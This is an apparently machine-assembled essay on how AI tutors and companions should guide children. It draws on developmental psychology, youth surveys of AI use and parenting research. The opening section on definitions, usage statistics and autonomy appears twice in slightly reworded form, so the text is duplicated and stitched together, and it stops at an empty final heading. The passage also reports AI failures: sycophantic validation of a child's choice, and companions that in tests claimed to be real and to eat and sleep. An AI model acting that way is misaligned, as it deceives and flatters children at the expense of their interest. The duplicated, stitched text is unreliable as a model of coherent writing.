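# Guidance and autonomy in AI tutors and companions for minors

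## Tutors, companions and how children learn to regulate themselves

An AI tutor is an AI system used for learning, and an AI companion is one used for continuing social or emotional conversation. Many children and teenagers now use both. Software gives them some of the help with hard tasks, decisions and bad evenings that used to come only from parents, teachers and friends. For about a century, developmental psychologists have studied how people give this help, because children seem to learn to direct themselves partly through the way other people direct them. AI systems are a new kind of helper, which raises the practical question of how they should guide a child without doing the child's thinking, choosing or coping.

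Suppose a ten-year-old has this homework problem: three quarters of a number is 18, so what is the number? She multiplies 18 by three quarters, gets 13.5, sees that this looks wrong, and types "just tell me" into a chatbot.

The reply can fail her in two ways. It can give the answer, 24, and show the working. The worksheet is then finished, but she has not found out why 13.5 was wrong, and she has learned that typing a sentence makes an unpleasant feeling stop. This is *taking over*, which means completing a step or task that the child was attempting. Or, if the developer has told the chatbot never to give answers, it can ask her what she thinks the first step is. She asked for help because she does not know, and another question of the same kind will probably send her to a different chatbot. A better reply would be "18 is three of the quarters, so how big is one quarter?" This gives her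 a way to look at the problem and leaves her a step that she can take.

An AI can mishandle a child's choices and feelings in the same two ways, by taking over or by giving no help. Suppose a boy asks whether to drop a friend who did not invite him to a birthday party. Answering "Yes, you deserve better" makes the choice for him. It may also be *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. A stock line about not giving personal advice does nothing to help him decide.

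Researchers who study how pupils ask for help distinguish *instrumental help-seeking*, asking for just enough help to carry on alone, from *executive help-seeking*, asking for the finished answer. A tired child may type "Just tell me," which looks like executive help-seeking, even when a hint would have satisfied her. To judge whether the help was useful, researchers often look at *persistence*, whether the child keeps trying at a hard task, which they usually measure by counting minutes spent or problems not skipped. They also look at *unassisted performance*, what the learner can do once the help is gone, because a child can do excellent work with help and learn nothing from it.

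### One chatbot, two jobs

The definitions of tutor and companion depend more on how a product is used than on its label. Some organisations build tutors, such as Khanmigo from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Others build companions, such as the invented characters on Character.AI. *Social AI Companions*, a risk assessment from Youth AI Safety Institute, a campaigning body that wants nobody under 18 to use these products, describes companions as designed for emotional attachment. In the institute's tests, the companions often claimed to be real, and to eat and sleep.

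Most schoolwork, though, goes through neither kind of product. In the survey behind Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), which covered 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, 70% used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while 14% used a dedicated tutor and 9% used AI characters or companions. (Common Sense Media is a US nonprofit that advises families about media, and the Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to it.)

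A general chatbot has no fixed role, so a child's conversation with it can move between tutoring and companionship. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who uses a chatbot to help him practise sample test questions. Before a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he and his grades would be OK. Helping with practice questions is tutoring, while reassuring him is a mild form of companionship. A child can seek both for the same test on the same evening.

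### How many minors use them

The newest American figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published on 27 October and based on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Among nine-year-olds, 36% had used an AI chatbot or companion, rising to 55% at age 11 and 73% at 13, the official minimum age on the most popular chatbots. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed using them "a lot".

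Common Sense Media's earlier survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), polled 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March. It found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with "nearly half" in the October survey. Use surely did not fall between the two surveys. The October survey seems to have asked about use in free time, which would leave out children who use chatbots only in class.

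Surveys in other rich countries give a similar picture, though they count different groups. In Britain, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, according to *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Germany's JIM survey questioned 1,200 people aged 12 to 19 between May and July 2026, and 75% of the AI users among them had used it for homework or learning, according to EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026). Kaiser-Müller (2026), in *Neue Studie*, reports that 94% of young Austrians use chatbots and 73% use AI tools for school. Hagen (2026), in *Studie*, reports that two thirds of Swiss 12- to 19-year-olds now use generative AI for research, up from less than a quarter two years earlier. In PISA 2025, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, most students used chatbots for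 school tasks, according to El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026).

How many children use AI for company or comfort is much harder to pin down. The published figures run from about a tenth to about two thirds:

| Source | Who, and when | What counted as personal use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK, ages 8–17, published May 2026 | Someone to talk to, or "as a friend" | 11% |
| Pew Research Center | US, ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
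| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems, ever | 37% of AI users |
| JED Foundation | US students, ages 9–17, published October 2026 | Companionship, or use when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, alongside schoolwork | Nearly two thirds |

The Pew figure comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,458 teenagers. OPB reported the figure from the JED Foundation, a mental health charity that surveyed 5,500 students. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording. A 17-year-old who feels overwhelmed and asks a chatbot to organize her tasks would count for JED, but very likely not for Pew. Common Sense Media's 37% is a share of the children who use AI, and it includes those who tried it once. Because 86% of the children in that survey use AI, this is roughly a third of the whole group.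 *Heranwachsende und KI* (Trültzsch-Wijnen, Eder-Jahn and colleagues, 2026) found that 15.7% of respondents in Austria had talked to chatbots about their worries and taken advice, which is near the low end. The often repeated claim that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions, which the Youth AI Safety Institute takes from a 2025 survey, is hard to reconcile with the 16% who told Pew they had used chatbots for casual conversation, unless respondents understood "companion" very broadly.

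When Common Sense Media asked children whom they turn to first with feelings or personal problems, 5% named a chatbot, 56% a trusted adult and 32% a friend. For schoolwork, 23% named a chatbot, as did 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds. This suggests that when children use chatbots for feelings, they mostly do so in addition to talking to people. However, 16% of the children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 would take their feelings to a chatbot first.

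Asking AI to "just tell me" is common. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 63% told Common Sense Media that they get an answer from it in some form, and 25% sometimes hand that answer in unchanged. But 77% use AI in ways that leave them to work out the answer themselves, such as checking finished work, so many teenagers do both.

### Self-regulation, autonomy and structure

*Self-regulation* is managing one's own attention, feelings and behaviour in pursuit of a goal. The mental skills behind it go by the name *executive function*: holding a goal in mind, resisting impulses and switching approach. Carlson (2024), in *Let Children Choose*, describes how her laboratory tests these skills in small children, with tasks such as waiting for a reward or remembering where an adult has hidden stickers. The ten-year-old with the fractions needs all of them. She has to remember that she is looking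 for the whole number, hold off typing for another minute, and drop multiplication when it fails. (Executive help-seeking, despite the name, is a separate idea.)

Children who struggle to regulate themselves, and so most need practice at it, use AI for schoolwork somewhat more often. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 56% of the AI users who struggle to stay focused on assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of the others. The gap was about the same between those who find it hard to keep going at something challenging and those who do not. A single survey cannot show whether weak self-regulation leads children to use chatbots more or using chatbots weakens their self-regulation.

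The word *autonomy* causes confusion in this field because two research traditions define it differently. Laurin and Joussemet (2017), in *Parental autonomy-supportive practices and toddlers' rule internalization*, point out that developmental researchers often call a child autonomous when she manages without supervision. In self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's account of motivation, autonomy means acting willingly, from reasons and values one accepts as one's own. The second meaning is more useful here, and acting without help can simply be called *independence*.

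A child can easily be independent without being autonomous, or autonomous without being independent. A boy who does his worksheet alone because he dreads his father's temper is working independently but not autonomously. A girl who asks her brother to explain fractions because she wants to understand them is acting autonomously, even though she depends on his help for the moment.

*Structure* means clear expectations, limits and feedback that show a child how to succeed. *Controlling behaviour* means pushing a child to act, think or feel in a set way, through orders, pressure, guilt or conditional approval. An adult can set the same limit in either way, and people often confuse the two because both involve an adult who wants something. "Homework comes before games, because you're too tired to think afterwards; do you want to start with English or maths?" is structure with *autonomy support*,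 which means taking the child's view seriously, offering real choices, giving reasons and leaving the child to act. "Do it now or the console goes in the bin" sets the same limit but is controlling, because it relies on a threat.

This is why children can be guided and still be autonomous. A child who wants to understand fractions but is stuck gains no autonomy from being left alone with the worksheet. She has her own reason to learn, and guidance can give her the means to act on it. Rules are also compatible with autonomy, as long as the child can come to see the point of them.

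A fair objection to all this is that "English or maths first?" is a trick, since parents know it gets the homework done. I think this is true in some cases, and the test is whether the child's answer changes anything and whether the stated reason is the real one. Tone does not settle it, because, as Laurin and Joussemet argue, a parent's threat or bribe remains one however softly the parent speaks. The same point applies with some force to chatbots, whose tone is nearly always pleasant.

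## Tutors, companions and how children learn to regulate themselves

An AI tutor is an AI system that someone uses to learn, and an AI companion is one that someone uses for continuing social or emotional conversation. Large numbers of children and teenagers now use both. They get from software some of the help with hard tasks, decisions and bad evenings that used to come only from parents, teachers and friends. For about a century, developmental psychologists have studied how people give children this help, because children seem to learn to direct themselves partly through the way other people direct them. The practical question for AI systems is how to guide a child without doing the child's thinking, choosing or coping.

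Suppose a ten-year-old has this homework problem: three quarters of a number is 18, so what is the number? She multiplies 18 by three quarters, gets 13.5, notices that it looks wrong, and types "just tell me" into a chatbot.

The reply can fail her in two ways. It can give the answer, 24, with the working. The worksheet is then complete, but she hasn't found out why 13.5 was wrong, and she has learned that typing a sentence makes an unpleasant feeling stop. This is *taking over*, which means completing a step or task that the child was attempting. The second failure occurs when the developer has set the chatbot never to give answers, and it asks her what she thinks the first step might be. She asked for help because she didn't know the first step, and another question of the same kind will probably send her to a different chatbot. A better reply would be "18 is three of the quarters, so how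 big is one quarter?" This gives her a way to look at the problem and leaves her a step that she can take.

An AI can give a child too much or too little help with both choices and feelings. Suppose a boy asks whether to drop a friend who did not invite him to a birthday party. If the AI replies, "Yes, you deserve better," it makes the choice for him. The reply may also be an example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. If the AI gives a stock line about not offering personal advice, it doesn't help him decide.

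Researchers who study how pupils ask for help distinguish *instrumental help-seeking*, asking for just enough help to continue alone, from *executive help-seeking*, asking for the finished answer. "Just tell me" looks like executive help-seeking, though a tired child may type it when a hint would have satisfied her. To judge whether help worked, researchers often measure *persistence*, whether the child keeps trying at a hard task, usually by counting minutes spent or problems not skipped. They also measure *unassisted performance*, what the child can do after the help is gone, since a child can do excellent work with help without retaining anything.

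### One chatbot, two jobs

These definitions depend on how a product is used, and its label is only a partial guide. Some organisations build products specifically as tutors, such as Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Others build companions, such as the invented characters on Character.AI. *Social AI Companions*, a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes companions as designed to create emotional attachment. The institute is a campaigning body that wants nobody under 18 to use them. In its tests, the companions often claimed to be real, and to eat and sleep.

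Most schoolwork, though, goes through neither kind of product. In the survey behind Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), which covered 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, 70% used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while 14% used a dedicated tutor and 9% used AI characters or companions. (Common Sense Media is a US nonprofit that advises families about media, and the Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to it.)

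A general chatbot has no fixed role, so a single conversation can move between tutoring and companionship. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who uses chatbots to practise sample test questions. Before a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grades would survive. That reassurance is a mild form of companionship, and a pupil can want it as well as tutoring for the same test on the same evening.

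### How many minors use them

The newest American figures, dated 27 October 2026, come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) and a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Among nine-year-olds, 36% had used an AI chatbot or companion. The share was 55% at age 11 and 73% at 13, the official minimum age on the most popular chatbots. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed it "a lot".

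In Common Sense Media's earlier survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which reached 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with "nearly half" in October. Use is unlikely to have fallen. The October survey seems to have asked about free time, which would leave out children who use chatbots only in class.

Surveys in other rich countries have similar findings, though they cover different groups. In Britain, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, according to *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom. In Germany, the JIM survey of 1,200 people aged 12 to 19, from the early summer of 2026, found that 92% had used AI at least occasionally and that 75% of those users had used it for homework or learning, according to EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers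 Have Used AI Applications* (2026). Among young Austrians, 94% use chatbots and 73% use AI tools for school, according to Kaiser-Müller (2026), in *Neue Studie*. Use has grown quickly in Switzerland, where two thirds of 12- to 19-year-olds now use generative AI for research, up from less than a quarter two years earlier, according to Hagen (2026), in *Studie*. In PISA 2025, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, most students used chatbots for school tasks, according to El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026).

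The number of children who use AI for company or comfort is much harder to estimate, and two American surveys give very different figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers, found that about one in eight did so. A survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that nearly two thirds did, as reported by OPB.

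| Source | Who, and when | What counted as personal use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK, ages 8–17, published May 2026 | Someone to talk to, or "as a friend" | 11% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems, ever | 37% of AI users |
| JED Foundation, in OPB | US, ages 9–17, published October 2026 | Use for schoolwork and also as a companion, or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two thirds |

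Most of the gap probably comes from the wording. A 17-year-old who feels overwhelmed and has a chatbot put her tasks in order would count in JED's figure, but very likely not in Pew's. Common Sense Media's 37% includes children who tried it once, and it is a share of the 86% who use AI, so it amounts to roughly a third of all the children surveyed. In Austria, *Heranwachsende und KI* (Trültzsch-Wijnen, Eder-Jahn and colleagues, 2026) puts the share who had talked to chatbots about their worries and taken advice at 15.7%. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. That is hard to reconcile with the 16% who told Pew they had used chatbots for casual conversation, unless respondents understood "companion" very broadly.

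It may be more useful to ask whom children turn to first. In a Common Sense Media survey, 56% said they would go first to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. For schoolwork, 23% would go first to a chatbot, as would 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Unhappy children are the group to watch, since 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 would take their feelings to a chatbot first.

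Teenagers often ask AI to "just tell me" the answer. Among those who use AI for schoolwork, 63% told Common Sense Media that they get an answer from it in some form, and 25% use such an answer unchanged. But 77% use AI in ways that leave them to work out the answer, such as checking finished work, so many do both.

### Self-regulation, autonomy and structure

*Self-regulation* is managing one's own attention, feelings and behaviour in pursuit of a goal. The mental skills behind it go by the name *executive function*: holding a goal in mind, resisting impulses and switching approach. Carlson (2024), in *Let Children Choose*, describes how researchers test these skills in small children, with tasks such as waiting for a reward or remembering the hiding places of stickers. The ten-year-old with the fractions needs all of them. She has to remember that she is looking for the whole number, hold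 off typing for another minute, and drop multiplication when it fails. (Executive help-seeking, despite the name, is a separate idea.)

Among children who use AI, those who struggle to regulate themselves, and so most need the practice, use it for schoolwork somewhat more often. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 56% of AI users who struggle to stay focused on assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other AI users. The gap was about the same between those who find it hard to keep going at something challenging and those who do not. A single survey cannot establish whether weak self-regulation leads children to use AI more or whether using AI weakens their self-regulation.

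The word *autonomy* causes confusion because two research traditions use it differently. Laurin and Joussemet (2017), in *Parental autonomy-supportive practices and toddlers' rule internalization*, point out that developmental researchers often call a child autonomous when she manages without supervision. In self-determination theory, an account of motivation from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, autonomy means acting from reasons and values one accepts as one's own. Here, *autonomy* has this second meaning, and *independence* means acting without help.

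A child can easily have independence without autonomy, or the reverse. A boy who does his worksheet alone because he dreads his father's temper is working independently but not autonomously. A girl who asks her brother to explain fractions because she wants to understand them is acting autonomously, even though she is relying on him for the moment.

*Structure* means clear expectations, limits and feedback that show a child how to succeed. *Controlling behaviour* means pushing a child to act, think or feel in a set way, through orders, pressure, guilt or conditional approval. An adult can set the same limit in either style, though people tend to confuse the two because both involve an adult who wants something. *Autonomy support* means helping a child while taking their view seriously, offering real choices, giving reasons and leaving them to act. "Homework comes before games, because you're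 too tired to think afterwards; do you want to start with English or maths?" combines structure with autonomy support. "Do it now or the console goes in the bin" is controlling because it enforces the same limit with a threat.

This is why guidance is compatible with autonomy. A child who wants to understand fractions but can't gains no autonomy from being left alone with the worksheet. She has her own reason to learn, and guidance can give her the means to act on it. Rules are compatible with autonomy too, as long as the child can come to see the point of them.

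Asking a child "English or maths?" is sometimes a trick that parents use to get the homework done. Whether it is one depends on whether the child's answer changes anything and whether the stated reason is the real one. Laurin and Joussemet argue that a threat or a bribe from a parent remains one however softly the parent speaks, so tone does not settle the question. This is quite relevant to chatbots, whose tone is nearly always pleasant.

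### From soothing to self-direction

A newborn can do very little about her own distress, so a caregiver does nearly all the regulating by picking her up, feeding her or dimming the light. Over the first year, she starts to regulate some of her distress herself by sucking her thumb or looking away from something overwhelming. By about her first birthday, she checks her father's face before deciding how to react to a dog.

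In 1982 the developmental psychologist Claire Kopp set out an influential sequence for these early years, and Laurin and Joussemet summarise its later steps. Between 12 and 18 months, children become aware of what other people expect and can start, keep up or stop an action, but only when a caregiver is there to ask. By about 24 months they can wait on request and begin to behave as expected with nobody watching, which Kopp called self-control. At about 36 months they develop what she called self-regulation, which is more flexible. For example, a two-year-old who has learned to use a quiet voice may whisper everywhere or nowhere, while a three-year-old begins to adjust to the setting, whispering in the library and shouting in the park.

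In a card-sorting task made famous by the psychologist Philip Zelazo and his colleagues, an experimenter asks a child to sort pictures by colour, then asks her to sort the same pictures by shape. Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, even though many can state the new rule correctly. Most five-year-olds switch to shape. Children know what to do well before they can make themselves do it, and this gap remains after age five.

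During the school years, children get better at holding longer plans in mind and noticing when they have not understood something. When upset, small children mostly go to an adult, but as they get older they also learn to distract themselves, and later to think about the situation differently. They also learn how to ask for help, which requires judging whether they are really stuck, what they are missing, and who would know. A third of American nine-year-olds already use chatbots, so many children are using them while still learning these skills.

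Adolescents' reasoning matures before their self-restraint. In a study published in 2019, Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Performance on calm reasoning tasks reached adult levels at around 16, while the ability to resist impulse, excitement and peer pressure kept maturing past 18. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg tested the effect of friends in a 2005 experiment with a driving game, in which players won more by driving on but lost if they crashed. Participants of all ages took more risks with friends present than alone, and the effect was larger in 13- to 16-year-olds than in adults. These are averages from laboratory tasks, and individuals differ widely, but they suggest that a developer who judges 16-year-olds by the quality of their typed arguments will overrate how well they can act on them when they are excited or with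 friends. Children also bring their weightiest questions to AI at this age. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 64% of AI users aged 16 and 17 had asked AI for advice on decisions about their future.

### How outside help becomes one's own

The oldest explanation still in wide use for how children learn to regulate themselves comes from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934. He held that a child's higher mental abilities appear first between people and then within the child. Speech was his main example. An adult helping a child with a jigsaw puzzle says "look for the edge pieces." Later the child says it aloud to herself, then mutters it, and eventually only thinks it.

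Vygotsky thought that young children talk to themselves to help them get out of difficulty, whereas the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had seen this talk as a sign of immaturity that dies out. Vygotsky tested his view by putting obstacles in children's way, such as making sure that a child who wanted to draw had no pencil of the right colour. The children's talk to themselves nearly doubled, which fits his view, and later research has generally supported him on this point. His stronger claim, that silent thought in words grows out of conversation, is much harder to test directly because nobody can observe speech becoming silent.

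If Vygotsky was right, the form of the help matters as well as its content. A child who often hears "What are you trying to find?" can one day ask herself the same question, but being told the answer is "24" gives her nothing to reuse. This is an inference from the theory and needs separate experiments to test it.

Vygotsky also introduced the term *zone of proximal development* for the distance between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help from someone more capable. In a 1976 paper, *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described good help within that zone. The paper brought the word *scaffolding* into psychology, meaning temporary help that fits what the learner cannot yet do alone. A tutor worked individually with thirty children aged three, four and five as they built a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. She let each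 child do as much as possible, tried words first when the child got stuck, and helped with her hands only when words failed. The three-year-olds often ignored her, and she spent much of her effort luring them back to the task. She mostly prompted and corrected the four-year-olds, while the five-year-olds used her to check what they had done.

From these sessions the three psychologists drew up a list of what a tutor does. She gets the child interested, cuts the task down to a manageable size and keeps the child aimed at the goal. She also points out the features that matter, shows how a step might be done and keeps frustration bearable. They warned that the major risk in easing frustration is that the child comes to depend too much on the tutor. That risk led to the later emphasis on *fading*, which means withdrawing the scaffolding step by step as the learner becomes more capable.

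They also argued that a learner has to be able to recognise a solution before she can produce one. This is a reason to sometimes show the ten-year-old a worked example rather than ban answers outright. The study was descriptive, with one tutor and no comparison group, so it could not show that this kind of tutoring teaches better than another. The tutor could also see the children's hands, while a chatbot that receives three typed words has far less information for judging what a child can nearly do.

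Scaffolding explains how a child becomes able to do something. It explains less about why she would keep doing it without an adult present, particularly when the task is dull, like tidying up or revising. Self-determination theory explains this through *internalisation*, the process by which a child takes in a rule from outside and makes it her own. Deci and Ryan describe it as a matter of degree. At one end, the child tidies up to earn a reward or avoid punishment. A little further along, she does it to avoid feeling ashamed, so nobody else need be present, but she still acts under pressure, which now comes from herself. Further still, she sees the point of tidying, because people tread on toys and break them. At the far end, tidying fits with other things she cares about, such as being someone who helps.

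According to the theory, people naturally tend to move along this range, and those around them can help or hinder this. Laurin and Joussemet list the elements of support that researchers in this tradition usually name: giving a reason that means something to the child, acknowledging how she feels about the request, offering some choice in how to do it, and asking without pressure. A child whose parents threaten her can obey fully but stop as soon as the threats end.

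### Toddlers at tidying-up time

Laurin and Joussemet tested whether this holds for children who can barely argue back. They brought two-year-olds and their main caregivers, nearly all of them mothers, into a laboratory in Montreal, filmed them on two visits, and repeated this when the children were three and a half. They collected complete data from 102 pairs at the first age and 85 at the second. After five minutes of free play, the experimenter asked the parent to get the child to clear up the toys, and to make it more the child's job than the parent's. Another room had a shelf of attractive toys that the child was not allowed to touch.

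Trained observers went through the recordings in 30-second segments. During the clean-up, they counted five behaviours as autonomy support: giving a reason, offering a choice, suggesting instead of ordering, describing the problem neutrally ("There are blocks left in the corner"), and singing a clean-up song. They counted physical force, threats or punishments, criticism and bribes as controlling behaviour. Separate teams scored the children for *committed compliance*, in which the child takes on cleaning up, or leaving the forbidden shelf alone, as her own task and keeps at it with few or no reminders. Researchers commonly take this as a sign that a young child has internalised a rule.

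Children of more supportive parents improved more, in an analysis that controlled for each child's compliance at age two, temperament and family circumstances. Children whose parents scored one standard deviation higher in autonomy support scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in committed compliance at three and a half (β = 0.27, p = .008). Controlling behaviour was associated with a slight decline (β = −0.22), though this only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05).

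In the simple correlations, autonomy support had practically no relation to how willingly the child tidied up at age two (r = .04). The relation appeared only a year and a half later (r = .26), so a parent who explained and offered choices would have seen no obvious benefit on the day. Controlling behaviour was associated with less willing compliance at age two (r = −.42), but that may only be because stubborn toddlers drive their parents to threats and bribes. More supportive parents were not noticeably less controlling (r = .11), so these seem to be separate habits, and a parent who stops using threats does not automatically start giving reasons and choices.

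The researchers did not assign these parents their habits, and parents who explain why children should tidy up probably differ from the others in ways that the covariates miss. Laurin and Joussemet do cite a 1985 experiment by Parpal and Maccoby in which parents learned to play in a way close to autonomy support, and their children complied more with requests a week later. Carlson, whose own studies of more than 350 families link autonomy support to stronger executive function, expects the influence to run both ways, with self-possessed children leading their parents to offer more choices. The Montreal sample was also small and fairly well educated, and researchers would need to pool many such studies to learn how far the pattern extends.

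A toddler's willingness to tidy up is an imperfect measure of autonomy. She may pick up blocks without reminders because she has accepted the reason for tidying as her own, or just because she likes pleasing her mother. A researcher can't tell which from half a minute of video, but could at least ask a ten-year-old why they tidied up.

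## What parenting research shows about supporting and controlling children

To find out whether autonomy support helps children with more than tidying up, researchers measure it by watching parents with their children or by asking someone, usually the child, what the parents are like.

### Watching parents and asking children

Researchers usually study how parents support preschoolers by watching them work on jigsaw puzzles together. *Parent Provision of Choice Is a Key Component of Autonomy Support* (Castelo, Meuwissen and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical session. The experimenter picks puzzles slightly too hard for the child alone, tells the parent to give whatever help they like, and leaves the room for ten minutes. Coders later watch the recording and rate the parent from 1 to 5 on four scales: fitting the help to what the child needs, giving hints and encouragement in a positive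 voice, taking the child's perspective when the child's attention wanders, and offering choices while keeping to the child's pace. They rate controlling and laissez-faire behaviour on separate scales.

Studies of teenagers mostly use questionnaires. In *The Moderating Role of Vertical Collectivism in South-Korean Adolescents' Perceptions*, South Korean adolescents read about a situation at home and rated how their mother's reaction would make them feel. Some of the reactions showed autonomy support and others showed *psychological control*, the research term for controlling a child through guilt, threats, harsh punishment or affection that depends on obedience.

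| What researchers score | Laurin and Joussemet, toddlers tidying up | Castelo and colleagues, preschoolers with puzzles | South Korean questionnaire, adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Counted when it occurs | Marked together with following the child's pace | "permits me to choose what to do" |
| Reasons | Counted when they occur | No separate mark | No item |
| Perspective-taking | No separate count | Marked only if the child drifts off the task | "willing to consider my point of view" |
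| Pressure | Force, threats and bribes | A general scale for control | "insists upon doing things her way" |
| Guilt and disapproval | Criticism | No separate mark | "she is disappointed in me" |

Two studies of "autonomy support" may have measured rather different things. For example, a parent who explains everything but offers no choices would score well in the Montreal research but only moderately well on the puzzle task.

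Most researchers now score support and control separately because, as *Longitudinal Association between Maternal Autonomy Support and Controlling Parenting* points out, some parents do a lot of both and others do little of either. Older data sets separate the two less carefully. In a large American study discussed again below, the autonomy support score for mothers of two-year-olds is their intrusiveness score reversed, so a mother who ignored her child could have scored well.

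### How large the links are

*Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, by Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, is the biggest review of this research. It pooled 238 studies from 38 countries, with 126,423 participants. Parental autonomy support correlated with children's well-being (life satisfaction, vitality and good mood) at r = 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.33). Psychological control correlated with ill-being (depression, anxiety and bad mood) at r = 0.26 (0.23 to 0.28). The review tested self-determination theory, and one of the reviewers, Richard Ryan, founded that theory with Deci, but the data and code are public.

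A correlation of 0.30 between parental support and children's well-being means that the two measures share 9% of their variance (0.30 squared). The other 91% of the differences in well-being are associated with other things, such as temperament, friends, money, and questionnaire errors. If families are split in half by how supportive the parents are, and both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 in 100 children from the more supportive half will be in the happier half of all children, compared with 40 in 100 from the less supportive half. That is a respectable result by the standards of psychology, but it doesn't accurately predict how any one child will turn out.

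Supportive parents tend to be less controlling, so part of each correlation could really belong to the other. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore put both into one model. Autonomy support still went with well-being (0.26) and, more weakly, with less ill-being (−0.14). Psychological control still went with ill-being (0.20), but its link with well-being shrank to −0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero. If these links are causal, a parent who gives up guilt and threats should expect a less anxious child, but would have to start doing something else to get a happier one. (All of this concerns parents, whose approval a child badly needs, so carrying it over to machines takes a further argument.)

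Most of the evidence linking parental support to well-being comes from adolescents and adults. The comparison by age included 28 studies of adolescents, where the correlation was 0.34, and 12 of adults looking back at or still dealing with their parents, where it was 0.23. Only four studies covered children aged 11 or under, too few for the reviewers to analyse separately. The evidence on psychological control applies more directly to the ten-year-old with the fractions, because it includes 26 studies of under-12s, in which control had a correlation of 0.28 with ill-being.

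Vasquez, Patall and colleagues (2015) pooled 36 correlational studies in *Parent Autonomy Support, Academic Achievement, and Psychosocial Functioning*. Children of more supportive parents did better at school, felt more competent and were more self-motivated. The strongest link was with psychological health, measured mostly as self-esteem and satisfaction with life. Individual studies of achievement had disagreed, and one from 1991 found no statistically significant correlation with school grades. Vasquez and colleagues also found stronger links when the support and the outcome belonged to the same part of life, so giving children more say over their clothes probably won't go with better marks in maths.

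### Choice and executive function

The two reviews contain little evidence on self-regulation, because Bradshaw's team did not search for studies of it and Vasquez's team found only a few. The best evidence on executive function comes from the puzzle sessions. Castelo and colleagues combined four samples from the American Midwest, totalling 366 children with an average age of three years and eight months. About half of the parents were fathers. One sample came from preschool programmes serving poor families and another from a shelter for homeless families.

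The children took different sets of tests, but every test required them to hold back an obvious response. In one, a child had to obey a nice bear puppet and ignore a naughty dragon. In another, she had to tap once when the experimenter tapped twice, and twice when he tapped once. Every child also did a tablet version of the card-sorting game.

After controlling for age, the researchers found a correlation of 0.31 between overall autonomy support and the combined test score. Offering choice had the strongest link (0.34), followed by fitting the help to the child (0.27), while hints and encouragement had a much weaker one (0.14). When the researchers put all three into one analysis, only offering choice still predicted the child's score. It explained an extra 4.1% of the variance in the combined score, and 4.9% in the sorting game.

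The researchers' explanation is that a child has to notice that she has options before she can control which one she takes. A child building a tower, for example, has to start with a wide base and save the turret, the piece she really wants, until the end. If her father hands her the pieces in the right order, the tower goes up faster, but she never has to keep the plan in mind or resist using the turret too early.

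I find this plausible, but the data support it only loosely. The choice scale also gives marks for following the child's pace, so pace could explain the effect. In the two low-income samples, choice mostly did not stand out from the other kinds of support. Those samples had only about 70 families each, so they may have been too small to detect an effect, or choice may matter less to children whose lives are less predictable. In *Dissecting parent autonomy support*, Castelo (2024) studied 127 parents and their two- to five-year-olds and found some positive links between autonomy support, children's liking for choice and executive function. Several of these links disappeared when the analysis accounted for age. Older preschoolers do better on executive function tests, and they may well like choosing more too.

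### Telling parents how to behave

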